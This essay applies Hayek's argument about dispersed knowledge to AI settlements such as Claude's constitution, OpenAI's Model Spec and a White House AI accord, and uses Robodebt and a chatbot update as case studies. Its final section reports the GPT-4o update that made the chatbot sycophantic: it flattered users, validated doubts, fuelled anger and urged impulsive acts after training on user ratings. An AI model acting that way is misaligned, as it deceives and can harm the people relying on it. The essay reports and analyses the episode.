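# Dispersed knowledge as an argument against centrally designed AI settlements

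## AI settlements and the knowledge argument in outline

The knowledge argument against centrally designed AI settlements is that a small group cannot gather the knowledge it would need to set good terms for everyone's life with advanced AI. It adapts the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that no central planner could collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because each person in the economy holds only a small part of it. Whether his claim also applies to writing rules for AI is an open question.

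An AI settlement is a lasting arrangement that fixes who controls advanced AI, what it may do, and how people share its benefits and burdens. Most real examples are partial, because an arrangement can settle one of these matters without the others. The term has no standard definition, but "settlement" has much the same sense here as in "constitutional settlement" or "peace settlement". It refers to terms that people expect to live under for a long time and that are hard to reopen.

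A settlement is centrally designed when a small group decides its content and the people it affects have no process for changing it. For example, if twelve people draft a text and an elected legislature then amends it line by line, the result is not centrally designed.

### Who writes the terms, and who can change them

Developers of AI models already publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's constitution* sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company treats the document as the final authority on that subject. As Fortune (2026) explained when Anthropic released it in January 2026, Claude critiques and revises its own answers against these principles during training, so changing a line can alter what a great many people hear from Claude. According to the document's credits, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant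 parts, and several Claude models contributed.

Anthropic asked outside experts for comments, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reported, but the company decides what goes into Claude's constitution. It plans to keep revising the document and expects some of its current thinking to look mistaken later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wanted Anthropic to commit to at least consulting Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to admitting publicly when it overrode either. That commitment would still give Claude's users no say in the changes.

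OpenAI's Model Spec serves the same purpose for OpenAI's models. It sets up a chain of command, described in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, in which the model should follow the Spec first and then applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. In the Spec's introduction, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI invites public discussion and promises to update the Spec continuously based on feedback and its experience serving users across the world. Users therefore supply some of the knowledge, while OpenAI keeps the decision rights, meaning the authority to decide regardless of who holds the relevant knowledge.

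A pact among a few leaders is another kind of settlement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to run internal controls on dangerous capabilities and on unintended hacking by its models, set up an internal team to check those controls, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all of this. The signatories said that "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" should adopt these terms, whether or not it signed.

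Very few people wrote that page. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and some administration officials helped shape it, according to reporting collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos came to the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Trump compared the result to a constitution, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

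The accord had no penalties or dates when the leaders signed it, but the same parties have since filled in part of it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as linking them to its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this plausibly satisfied the accord, though it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, who agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.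 By mid-November VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) described Huang as Nvidia's former chief executive. Nvidia still attended the December meeting, which is slight evidence that the pact can outlast the people who signed it.

The signatories also mostly control changes to the accord. They are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that they did not provide for a common government auditor or a single testing method. Congress could supersede the accord with a statute, and the signatories wrote that it may make sense to codify the steps over time. So American voters could change it indirectly, through Congress, and people elsewhere would have to work through their own governments.

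In the purest case, which is hypothetical, one AI project run by a company or a state gains a lead so large that no rival can resist or undo its decisions, and its leaders then set terms for everyone. Only those leaders could change the terms, and perhaps not even they could if they had built the terms into AI systems that enforce them and block amendment. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* is an essay on the transition to AI far more capable than any human. It does not assume a single winner, but its author expects people in that period to make decisions that "could set the course of the future indefinitely". The essay warns against fixing on an ideal end state, arguing that past generations were confident about their utopias and wrong in ways their descendants found obvious.

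A project with a decisive lead in AI could settle everything, in a way that nobody could leave or override. Neither the companies' rules nor the accord comes close to this. They leave the sharing of AI's benefits largely untouched, customers can leave a company, and a legislature can override a pact. The knowledge argument would matter most for a project with a decisive lead, but there is no experience of such a case to learn from.

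### A rule for patients with a terminal illness

Suppose twelve people must set a single worldwide rule on what medical AI may tell patients with a terminal illness. They are kind and clever, and they have read the medical literature. They decide that when a patient asks how long they have to live, the AI must give the most accurate estimate it can, and that it must tell nobody else unless the patient agrees. The rule sounds humane, but to judge whether it is a good one, they would need to know a lot that isn't in the literature.

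They would need to know its unintended effects. Patients may learn that the question gets them a number and stop asking questions, including ones about pain that the AI could have helped with. Relatives may take the phone away. Doctors who dread the conversation may leave it to the AI. A committee would be guessing at all of this, but a nurse might see within a month or two which of these things was happening on her ward, and a nurse in another country might see the opposite.

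The rule can also cause local harms, which fall on particular people or places and may not show in overall figures. Say it serves 97 patients in 100 well, and most of the other three live in districts where no clinic stocks morphine. A woman there learns at home, at night, that she has six weeks to live, and there is nothing to ease them. Elsewhere a household shares one phone, and the eldest son reads the answer first, whatever the twelve have decided about the patient's agreement. In a global survey, the rule would still look like a success. The pharmacist knows about the morphine and the family knows about the phone, but neither has any particular reason to write to the committee.

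The twelve would also have to know what the people under the rule value. Some patients want to hear everything, while others want their children to carry the news and would find a stranger's frankness cruel. A man may want to know the number, but only after his daughter's wedding. Since a single rule cannot suit all of them, the twelve must weigh one person's wish to know against another's wish to be spared, so they need some idea of how much each wish matters to the person who has it. A survey would help, but it would mostly reach people who are well, and they may want something different when they are ill.

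The committee could fall back on a looser rule, under which the AI first asks each patient how much they want to know. This is a framework rule, which leaves people to decide the particulars, so its authors need far less knowledge than they would to write detailed terms. They still need some, because asking a patient "do you want to know how long you have?" already tells them something about their prognosis.

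### The premises

The argument that the example illustrates runs as follows.

1. To judge whether an AI settlement is good, one must know its side effects, its local harms and the values of the people it will bind.
2. Much of this knowledge is dispersed: many people hold it, and none of them has more than a small part.
3. No small group can gather enough of it in time and in a usable form.
4. A more inclusive way of making or revising the settlement would use more of it.
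5. So a centrally designed settlement will tend to be worse, in these respects, than one that people make or revise more inclusively.

Under premise 2, much of the relevant knowledge is dispersed, but not all of it. Survival statistics, for example, are published in journals that the twelve can read. How strongly the premise applies also depends on the subject of the settlement. The four layers of the White House accord draw mainly on technical knowledge that the signatory companies hold, so a small group of their leaders is fairly well informed from the start. Those leaders know less about the accord's side effects. Arnold & Porter think the terms could spread through contracts, procurement rules and insurance to firms that never signed, and those firms know best what compliance would cost them.

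Premise 3 depends heavily on its qualifications. Given thirty years and a large staff, the twelve might learn a great deal about dying patients, but leaders seldom spend that long on a pact, and the accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed page in about a week. Usable form matters too, because a hundred thousand interview transcripts would be of little help to a committee that cannot read them. The nurse may also be unable to write down some of what she knows, for example that a question about time is really a question about pain. The obvious challenge is that AI could do the listening and the reading. One reader of the Forethought essay went further, asking in a comment whether a safe, aligned superintelligence would not be much better suited than humans to answering such questions.

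People who appeal to dispersed knowledge often leave premise 4 unsaid, but the argument fails without it. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that the twelve would be ignorant of much that matters. Everyone else might be too, or might do worse. Hayek could point to the market as a working alternative to central planning, but there is no equally obvious alternative for writing rules for AI. A worldwide referendum on the medical rule would be very inclusive, but most voters would have no recent experience of a deathbed, and the nurse's knowledge would be reduced to a single yes or no. Twelve people who spent a month in hospices might well use more of the relevant knowledge than the referendum would.

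So the premise needs a process that lets people use what they know, and involving many people does not guarantee one. Revising a settlement may bring in more knowledge than drafting it. If hospitals can report how the rule affects their patients, and the rule changes in response, it can draw on knowledge that no earlier consultation would have caught. Some of that knowledge does not exist at the time of drafting. Forethought's point about utopias is partly of this kind, since nobody today can say what their grandchildren will have learned, but a settlement that stays open to amendment could use that knowledge later. The essay therefore favours keeping many futures possible and arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time. Another reader replied that people cannot agree on anything of significance, so the hope of a useful consensus is itself utopian. That objection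 counts more against versions of premise 4 that rest on consensus than against versions that let different places live under different terms.

The conclusion is limited to side effects, local harms and values, and it describes only a tendency. A central design might still be better on balance because it is quicker or more coherent. Twelve people may also already know nearly all they need to decide whether an AI should be allowed to help somebody make a pathogen.

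### Consent, motive and bad reasoning

The knowledge argument is easily confused with other objections to central design, such as the objection from consent, which holds that nobody may impose terms on people who have not agreed to them. That objection would apply even if the twelve knew everything and ruled perfectly. Forethought's essay allows for a moral view of this kind, on which a future that a dictator brought about by seizing power could not count as near-best, however benevolent the dictator. If every patient on earth freely signed the decision over to the twelve, the objection from consent would lapse, but the knowledge argument would still apply because the twelve would not know about the morphine.

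Some critics question the designers' motives and expect them to look after themselves. People who distrust the accord because companies wrote their own controls are making this complaint. So is California's attorney general, who alleges in a lawsuit, as ITPro reported, that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The natural remedy is to find better-motivated designers or to watch the present ones more closely. Neither step would give the designers knowledge they lack, such as what happens in a household that shares one phone.

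The knowledge problem is also different from bad reasoning. A committee can fall into groupthink, misread statistics or trust its first idea too much, and better procedures or cleverer members might fix that. But someone who reasons flawlessly from the facts they have can still go wrong because the facts that mattered were elsewhere.

A proponent of the knowledge argument can therefore grant that the twelve designers are intelligent and well-meaning. But such people can also notice what they do not know, and if they accept the argument's premises, they have their own reason to consult widely, leave some matters undecided, or let others amend what they write. The argument is partly advice to them. It has much less force against designers who care nothing for the people under their terms, and critics of those designers have to rely mainly on objections about consent and motive.

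## Hayek's argument and the ways knowledge can be dispersed

Hayek developed his claim about knowledge during the socialist calculation debate, a dispute over whether a socialist economy could work at all. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. He argued that if the state owned every mine and factory, nobody would trade them, so they would have no market prices, and planners could not tell which use of a resource was worth most. *Algorithms and the Abuse of Reason* (Masala, 2024) recounts that Mises also thought people would have less reason to discover anything if they could not profit from it.

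The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. In the scheme Masala describes, the board starts with arbitrary prices and watches how firms and consumers react. It then raises the price of goods that run short and lowers the price of goods that go unsold until supply matches demand. Lange expected this to give much the same result as a competitive market. He was grateful to Mises for making socialists face the problem.

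Lange agreed that an economy needs prices, and the dispute moved to what his board would have to know to set them. Hayek took up this question. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* explains that he went beyond Mises, his mentor, by arguing that planners would lack the information they needed even if socialism had no trouble with incentives.

Economists called people's tastes, the available resources and the known techniques "data", which means things given. Hayek (1937), in *Economics and knowledge*, asked to whom they were given. An economist can assume in theory that he has all of them, but nobody in the economy does. A brickmaker knows about bricks, a family knows how much it is saving for a house, and each plans by guessing what the other will do. Hayek called this the division of knowledge and thought it at least as important as the division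 of labour. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used this point to argue against central planning. Once somebody has all the facts, finding the best use of resources is a matter of logic, but an economy depends on knowledge "which is not given to anyone in its totality".

Parts of that paper count against Lange's board in particular. Planners work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek also remarked that prices work less well as they become more rigid, and a board's prices would stay fixed between revisions. Hayek (2002) went further in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture. A board that corrects prices by trial and error needs a list of goods to price, and he held that people find out which things are goods in the first place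 through competition.

Hayek argues that planners lack the knowledge they would need, and that market prices put this knowledge to use even though nobody collects it. These two claims need separate evidence, because the first could be true even if markets also worked badly.

### How a price uses what nobody has collected

Hayek illustrates the positive half with tin. Either somebody finds a new use for tin or one source of supply disappears, and Hayek stresses that it does not matter which. Suppose a mine closes while tin is selling for $20 a kilo (the prices here are invented). The mine's customers know they have lost their supplier, so they go to other sellers and bid the price up to $25.

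The manager of a cannery on another continent has heard nothing about the mine and sees only the new price of $25. But he knows, as nobody outside his plant does, that putting half his fruit in glass jars makes sense once tin costs more than $23, so he switches. A firm that makes solder has no good substitute for tin, so it pays the $25. The remaining tin goes to solder, where it is harder to replace, and no official has had to ask either firm about its business.

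Canneries then buy more jars, so the price of glass rises and other users of glass begin to economise too. A mine that could not cover its costs when tin sold at $20 may reopen at $25. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. Henderson (2024), in *Teaching Notes on Hayek, “The Use of Knowledge in Society”*, asks students why it is significant that the cause makes no difference. A good answer is that the cannery should do the same thing whether a mine has closed or somebody has invented a new alloy, so its manager does not need to know which happened.

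The manager's knowledge of glass jars also stays in the cannery, and it affects others through what he buys. To get the same result, a planner would have to ask every user of tin what a switch would cost and hope they answered honestly.

Classroom experiments give some support to this. Cyril Morong, a retired economics teacher who commented on Henderson's notes, used to have his students play a trading game devised by the economist Vernon Smith. Only Morong knew the supply and demand curves, but the students' average price still came out close to where the curves crossed. Hayek granted in 1968 that such tests were possible, but thought their results would be of little interest because the experimenter already knows the facts that competition is supposed to discover. He was probably too dismissive, because the game does show traders reaching a price that none of them had the information to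 calculate, even though it cannot show that markets find anything new.

An economy is very different from a classroom, though, and Hayek acknowledged some of the differences. In his 1937 paper, he admitted that he largely didn't know how people learn what they need to know. He also pointed out that a market can settle merely because some people never learn facts that would change their plans. For example, the solder firm might pay $25 for years because nobody there has heard of a cheaper alloy.

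Hayek's critics suggest other limits. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who has no faith in central planning either, objects in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) that a market responds to people's needs only as far as they have money. The cannery that gives up its tin may feed poor families, and the firm that outbids it may make ornaments. Shalizi also thinks conditions would have to be "so extreme as to be absurd" for prices to be all a decision-maker needs to know. The price of tin doesn't reflect what a mine does to the river below it, for instance, unless somebody makes the owners pay for the damage. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) questions whether competition in innovation is a clear benefit, given that nobody can predict its consequences.

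The positive half is therefore weaker. It also applies less well to AI settlements, since nobody trades a settlement's clauses, so no clause has a price that could rise when it starts doing harm. The negative half might apply, but that depends on why the planners lack the knowledge. People who cite Hayek tend to combine several reasons. The knowledge may be scattered, it may go out of date quickly, part of it may be tacit, and part of it may not exist until people act and choose. Each of these problems would need a different remedy.

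### Scattered facts and stale facts

A farmer may know that one of his fields drains badly in its southeast corner. The ministry doesn't know this, and a thousand other farmers have facts like it. This is the simplest way knowledge can be scattered. Economists now call it local knowledge, though Hayek never used the term, according to Econlib. Collecting more information would overcome the problem, since the farmer can write the fact on a form or an inspector can walk the field after rain.

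In 1945 Hayek thought that knowledge of this kind could not reach the centre in statistical form, because statisticians have to abstract from small differences. That was a good objection to the ministries of his day, but it is weaker against a modern database, which can store details about the southeast corner of every field without averaging them, provided somebody thinks to ask about drainage. Getting honest answers from the farmer is a harder problem. Shalizi points out that people will lie to planners about what they have and what they can produce, and says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with that. A farmer who expects a higher quota for good land has a reason to exaggerate how much of his land is wet.

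Other facts are easy to report but soon useless. Hayek's example is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, cargo ships that sail without a fixed schedule. He knows that a certain ship will leave on Thursday with room to spare, but it will have sailed by the time a planning ministry records this. Faster collection would fix the problem, and a live booking system would do much of what the shipper did.

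Hayek claimed that economic problems arise only because things change, and he conceded that a comprehensive plan would be far easier to draw up if planners could set it for a long period and stick to it. This matters more for some terms of an AI settlement than for others. Detailed terms about how a hospital ward uses AI could be out of date within a year, while a ban on helping people make pathogens would stay relevant much longer.

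Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, although choosing the experts is itself a problem. He objected to the idea that scientific knowledge is the only kind.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

Even a questionnaire that everyone answered instantly and honestly would miss some knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and called what we cannot tell tacit knowledge. A cyclist, for example, stays upright without being able to explain how. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay in defence of markets, gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he behaved the last time they met, but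 she could not list these cues if her head office asked for them.

Hayek was referring to this kind of knowledge in 1968 when he described skills that their owner could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency". Vernon Smith, the economist behind the trading game, learned from Hayek to separate knowing how from knowing that. Smith (2015), in *Discovery processes, science, and ‘knowledge–how’*, notes that Hayek credited the distinction to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. The political scientist James Scott later based much of his criticism of state planning on this sort of practical local knowledge.

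If people cannot say what they know, an outsider may still be able to learn it from what they do. Polanyi rightly thought that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. Yet cars can now drive themselves, and the engineers who built them relied heavily on training systems with data from the road, not on drivers' explanations. So people can pass on tacit knowledge without words, provided that the learner has enough examples of the skill in use and some way to tell good performance from bad.

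The Cosmos Institute replies first that driving is mostly a matter of seeing and moving, while the bank manager is interpreting a person. Its second reply is that any record of her meetings leaves things out, because somebody chose to keep the transcript and the loan's outcome but not the handshake. The Institute concludes from this that a trained system cannot fully escape human judgment, even in principle.

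That seems too strong. If handshakes matter, a bank can record them, and once it learns whether the owner repaid, it can check whether its records were good enough. The objection is stronger where nobody can say what a good outcome would be. A nurse who stays quiet at the right moment also shows skill, but no later event, like the repayment of a loan, shows whether she was right.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

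Hayek's 1968 lecture makes a more radical claim, that competition is a way of discovering facts that would otherwise "remain unknown or at least would not be used". Although a planner could find existing facts that nobody is using, no amount of collecting will turn up a fact that does not exist until somebody tries something.

The Cosmos Institute retells a story about this by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother who has tried everything to calm a teething child buys a colourful toy from a travelling salesman for five dollars, and the child is delighted. She then sees that the toy is just some marbles in a clear plastic container. She had both in her kitchen and could have made it for less than a dollar. Kirzner says she had the information but lacked the alertness to act on it.

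The story does not show that the knowledge had yet to come into existence. The marbles were already in the kitchen. She lacked the idea of combining them, which a neighbour or a parenting leaflet could have supplied as well as a salesman did. At most, nobody knew that this particular child would like the toy until he saw it. The story does show a different but real problem for planners, who might still fail to think of the toy even with a complete inventory of every kitchen in the country.

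The Sony Walkman looks like a better case. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 over objections from the rest of the company. According to a Cosmos Institute essay, Sony's surveys had consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The essay argues that better data would not have helped, because people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed.

Perhaps it was, but the case is also what we would expect if surveys were simply a poor tool for asking people about a thing they had never held. Morita's own evidence was that people carried large stereos to the beach and played music in their cars, which anyone could have seen before the launch. If he could infer demand from what people did, then some of the relevant knowledge already existed, and Sony's researchers had looked for it in the wrong place. A defender of the stronger reading can reply that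 Morita was guessing and that only the launch turned the guess into knowledge. That is a fair reply, but we remember this guess because it was right. To learn much from it, we would need to know how often executives overrule their market research and turn out to be wrong.

A stronger argument for the claim is based on how people respond to one another. Hayek noted in 1937 that each person has to plan around everyone else's decisions. As people learn what others are doing, they change their own plans, which gives the others something new to learn, and he saw no reason why this should ever end. Everything a town's residents could report before a new rule takes effect would therefore not fully show how the town will respond, because they have not yet seen how their neighbours will react and many have not made up their minds.

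In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that we could probably predict the result of a ball game if we knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart and muscles at every moment of the game. He used this as an example of facts that are too hard to ascertain, but it works at least as well as an example of facts that do not exist yet. A defender's state of mind in the sixtieth minute depends on what happened in the fifty-ninth, so nobody could know it without playing the game or simulating it very accurately.

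We can get this kind of knowledge only by running the process, though we can sometimes run it on a small scale. Sony could have lent a hundred Walkmans to strangers and learned whether they enjoyed using them, but it would not have learned what rival firms would build in response or what would happen to music sales. A trial in one place also misses effects that appear only once everybody takes part.

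Hayek could not say how much knowledge comes into being only through trying things. He explained that since we do not know in advance what competition might discover, we cannot measure how much of it competition did discover. He thought we could only compare societies that rely on competition with societies that do not, and that the history of civilisation settled the matter in favour of competition. Societies differ in many other ways too, so this is thin support for a claim on which so much of the argument depends. It is reasonable to believe that some knowledge comes only from trying things, but much harder to say how large a share of what planners need does.

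### Would a faster computer have answered Hayek?

Lange took Hayek's objection to be that the calculations would take too long, and he came to think that computers had settled the dispute. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), an essay that Masala quotes, he wrote that he would now answer Hayek by putting the equations on an electronic computer and getting the solution "in less than a second". He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age.

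In his Nobel lecture, Hayek said that modern computers should make it easy enough to put the data into the formulas, and that the real difficulty was finding out the particular facts. Six years earlier, he had granted that an economy could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone "possessed or could acquire" were at one central point and somebody could enter it into a computer. That is a large concession to Lange, although "could acquire" includes much that nobody has yet discovered.

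Shalizi argues that the sums are hard as well. He takes up linear programming, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered for finding the best plan. The planner gives each product a weight, adds up the weighted quantities, and looks for the plan with the highest total that the economy's resources and techniques allow. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints, and a solution that has to come within *ε* of the best one, the number of steps that good algorithms are guaranteed not to exceed grows in proportion to

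(*m* + *n*)^(3/2) × *n*² × log(1/*ε*).

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of quantities, *n*, the time needed to solve the problem grows roughly as *n* to the power 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

Shalizi cites the economist Alec Nove's estimate that the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could solve a planning problem of this size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and the one second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years. Accepting a less precise answer shortens the computation only slightly, because the time required depends on the logarithm of the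 permitted error.

Calculating only the prices and letting people trade at them wouldn't help either, since as far as anyone knows that is just as hard. Lange's original board avoids this difficulty because it would have found prices by watching for shortages. Shalizi also cites work by Rob Axtell in which traders dealing only in pairs get close to a set of equilibrium prices in time proportional to *n*² × log(1/*ε*), much faster than any known central method. The result depends on the order in which they trade, so it may not be the one a planner would have picked.

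These figures do not rule out planning permanently, though the computational barrier is receding more slowly than Lange hoped. The formula gives an upper limit for every problem of this type, and a real economy might be easier to plan, although Shalizi doubts it because so many industries compete for the same labour. Computers are also getting faster. By his numbers, ten doublings of speed would cut the computation from a thousand years to about one. If the economy needs a million places instead of a thousand, he expects it to take more than a century for computers to become fast enough.

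Shalizi ends up close to Hayek on the inputs, however. The method needs complete and accurate knowledge of resources and techniques before it can start. It also needs somebody to set the weights, such as how many towels a nappy is worth. Shalizi doubts any planner could come up with real preferences over millions of goods, and he thinks a vote on a summary of the plan would leave officials to fill in the rest according to their own values. Even a plan that everyone had agreed to would disappoint people, because they were guessing about what they wanted. He therefore thinks planners would need constant feedback from the people who live with the plan. Although he criticizes markets, he knows of nothing else that provides this feedback as well as they do. Masala likewise concludes that computing power is not the issue, because some of the information is tacit and some does not exist yet.

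The computational side of this dispute hardly matters for AI settlements. The twelve people writing the medical rule have no equations for a faster computer to solve. They do face Shalizi's problem with the weights, because they have to balance some patients' wishes against others'.

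## Who knows about side effects and local harms

According to premise 2 of the knowledge argument, much of the knowledge needed to judge an AI settlement is dispersed. The medical rule made this easy to accept, because somebody on the spot would immediately notice a lack of morphine or a shared phone. But some harms go unnoticed by the people who suffer them and show up only when somebody compares thousands of cases. Others leave traces only in the records of the company that runs the AI system. A small central group might find these harms sooner than the public, so it makes sense to test the premise separately for each kind of harm.

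### A debt that the debtor knew was false

The Australian government scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover welfare overpayments. The system was far simpler than modern AI, since it mostly compared two sets of records and did some division. But its errors are easy to follow, and a royal commission later took evidence on who had known about them.

People on benefits reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, and their payment for each fortnight depended on what they had earned in it. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker over the year or some part of it. According to the commission's account, reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department compared the two records and asked people to explain any disagreement online. If someone didn't reply or couldn't account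 for the gap, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights. For any fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid, it demanded the difference back.

A casual worker on Newstart, then Australia's unemployment benefit, might alternate all year between fortnights when she earns A$2,000 and fortnights when she earns nothing, 13 of each. According to Services Australia's *A guide to Australian Government payments*, a single person without children could get up to A$528.70 a fortnight in 2016. The first A$104 of fortnightly income did not reduce the payment, each dollar between A$104 and A$254 cut it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 cut it by 60 cents. The worker reports her income truthfully and correctly receives nothing for the fortnights when she works and A$528.70 for each of the others.

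Averaging turns her A$26,000 a year into A$1,000 in every fortnight. With that income, her payment would fall by

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = 75 + 447.60 = A$522.60,

which leaves her A$6.10. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid her by A$522.60 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and it bills her for A$6,793.80. (This ignores some details of the benefit, such as credits that let people keep more of it when they take up work.)

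She knows that the bill is wrong. Nobody could tell this from the annual figure alone, because she would also have earned A$26,000 by making A$1,000 every fortnight. Hayek complained that planners' statistics lump unlike things together, and here the annual total left out what she earned in each fortnight, which was the fact needed to check the bill.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose test case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford recounts on Austaxpolicy that she worked full-time for the first half of the Australian financial year (July to June), then stopped to study. She claimed a student benefit only for the second half, and she found it "really obvious" that the department had averaged her income over all twelve months. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts*, the department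 added up a person's income for the year from every employer they had worked for at any time while on benefits, then multiplied the total by the share of the year they had spent on benefits. This meant that wages earned before a claim could count against it.

Whiteford analysed official data on people who received benefits between 2010 and 2019. Among those with earnings, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments and about 5% of people on Newstart had a stable income over the year. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income differed from their own average by more than A$200 a fortnight. So averaging gave the wrong fortnightly income for nearly everyone with earnings.

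That finding also shows why Robodebt only partly supports premise 2. Which fortnights a particular woman had worked was local knowledge, but it was well known that most people's earnings varied. Whiteford's figures came from the Department of Social Services. The Department of Human Services had also run a pilot, with results the commission found alarming. They indicated that 60% of the interventions planned for the full scheme would lead to probably inaccurate debts.

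The department even had much of the local knowledge, because people had declared their income when they claimed. The scheme's designers treated the tax data as the primary source instead. In January 2017 a minister learned that a long-serving official had spoken to a journalist about the scheme's errors. According to a summary of the official's complaints, reproduced by Self Employed Australia, a rule prohibited checking the automated results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided.

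Officials did ask people to explain the discrepancies, but they asked about periods up to five years earlier and treated silence as grounds for a debt. A worker who knew exactly which fortnights she had worked in 2011 might have had no payslips left to prove it in 2016. People know more about their own lives than officials do, but this advantage shrinks as they forget details and throw away records.

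Robodebt lasted mainly because officials lacked the motive to stop it, not because they were ignorant of its problems. During 2016 senior managers left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister, and in 2017 two departments deceived the Ombudsman's office, which was investigating. By then public criticism was "deafening", in the commission's word, but the scheme ran for more than two more years. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people. After a further settlement, The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put the number of people affected at more than 440,000 and the total redress at about A$2.4 billion.

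Averaging also occurred outside Robodebt. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a related method that officials used when they could not tell exactly when somebody had earned their wages. The law did not permit the method in those situations, and the worker could often have told them the dates. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with frontline staff, a reference group on the experiences of benefit recipients, and some time in frontline jobs for senior staff. These recommendations assume that people near the harm know something useful. The evidence supports this, although in Robodebt the people at the top already knew enough to stop.

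### A chatbot that people liked in tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was unusually frank about what it knew before the launch.

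OpenAI had run the update through its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. No test at this stage measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Forced to choose between these impressions and the figures, the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

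The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, compared with about four years for Robodebt. OpenAI could easily undo its change and had little reason to defend it, and users could compare the new model with the one they had used the week before. These dates come from OpenAI, which has an incentive to make its response look quick.

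The expert testers are a problem for a simple version of the knowledge argument, in which outsiders have tacit knowledge that planners lack. The testers had that kind of knowledge, and they worked for the company. The central group had their useful warning but gave more weight to its numbers. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its launch decision was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

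Users did not simply know better than OpenAI, since much the same public approved of the model in the A/B tests and complained about it a few days later. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with its other signals. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. So feedback from the people affected probably helped cause the harm.

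The most likely explanation is that ratings and complaints draw on different things that users know. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is truthfully reporting that they enjoyed it. They may see the problem only after a week of such answers, or when they notice that the chatbot calls everyone else's ideas brilliant too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. If the model keeps confirming a man's suspicions about his neighbour, he might never complain. His sister might notice the problem before he does, but she has no way to rate the answers he gets.

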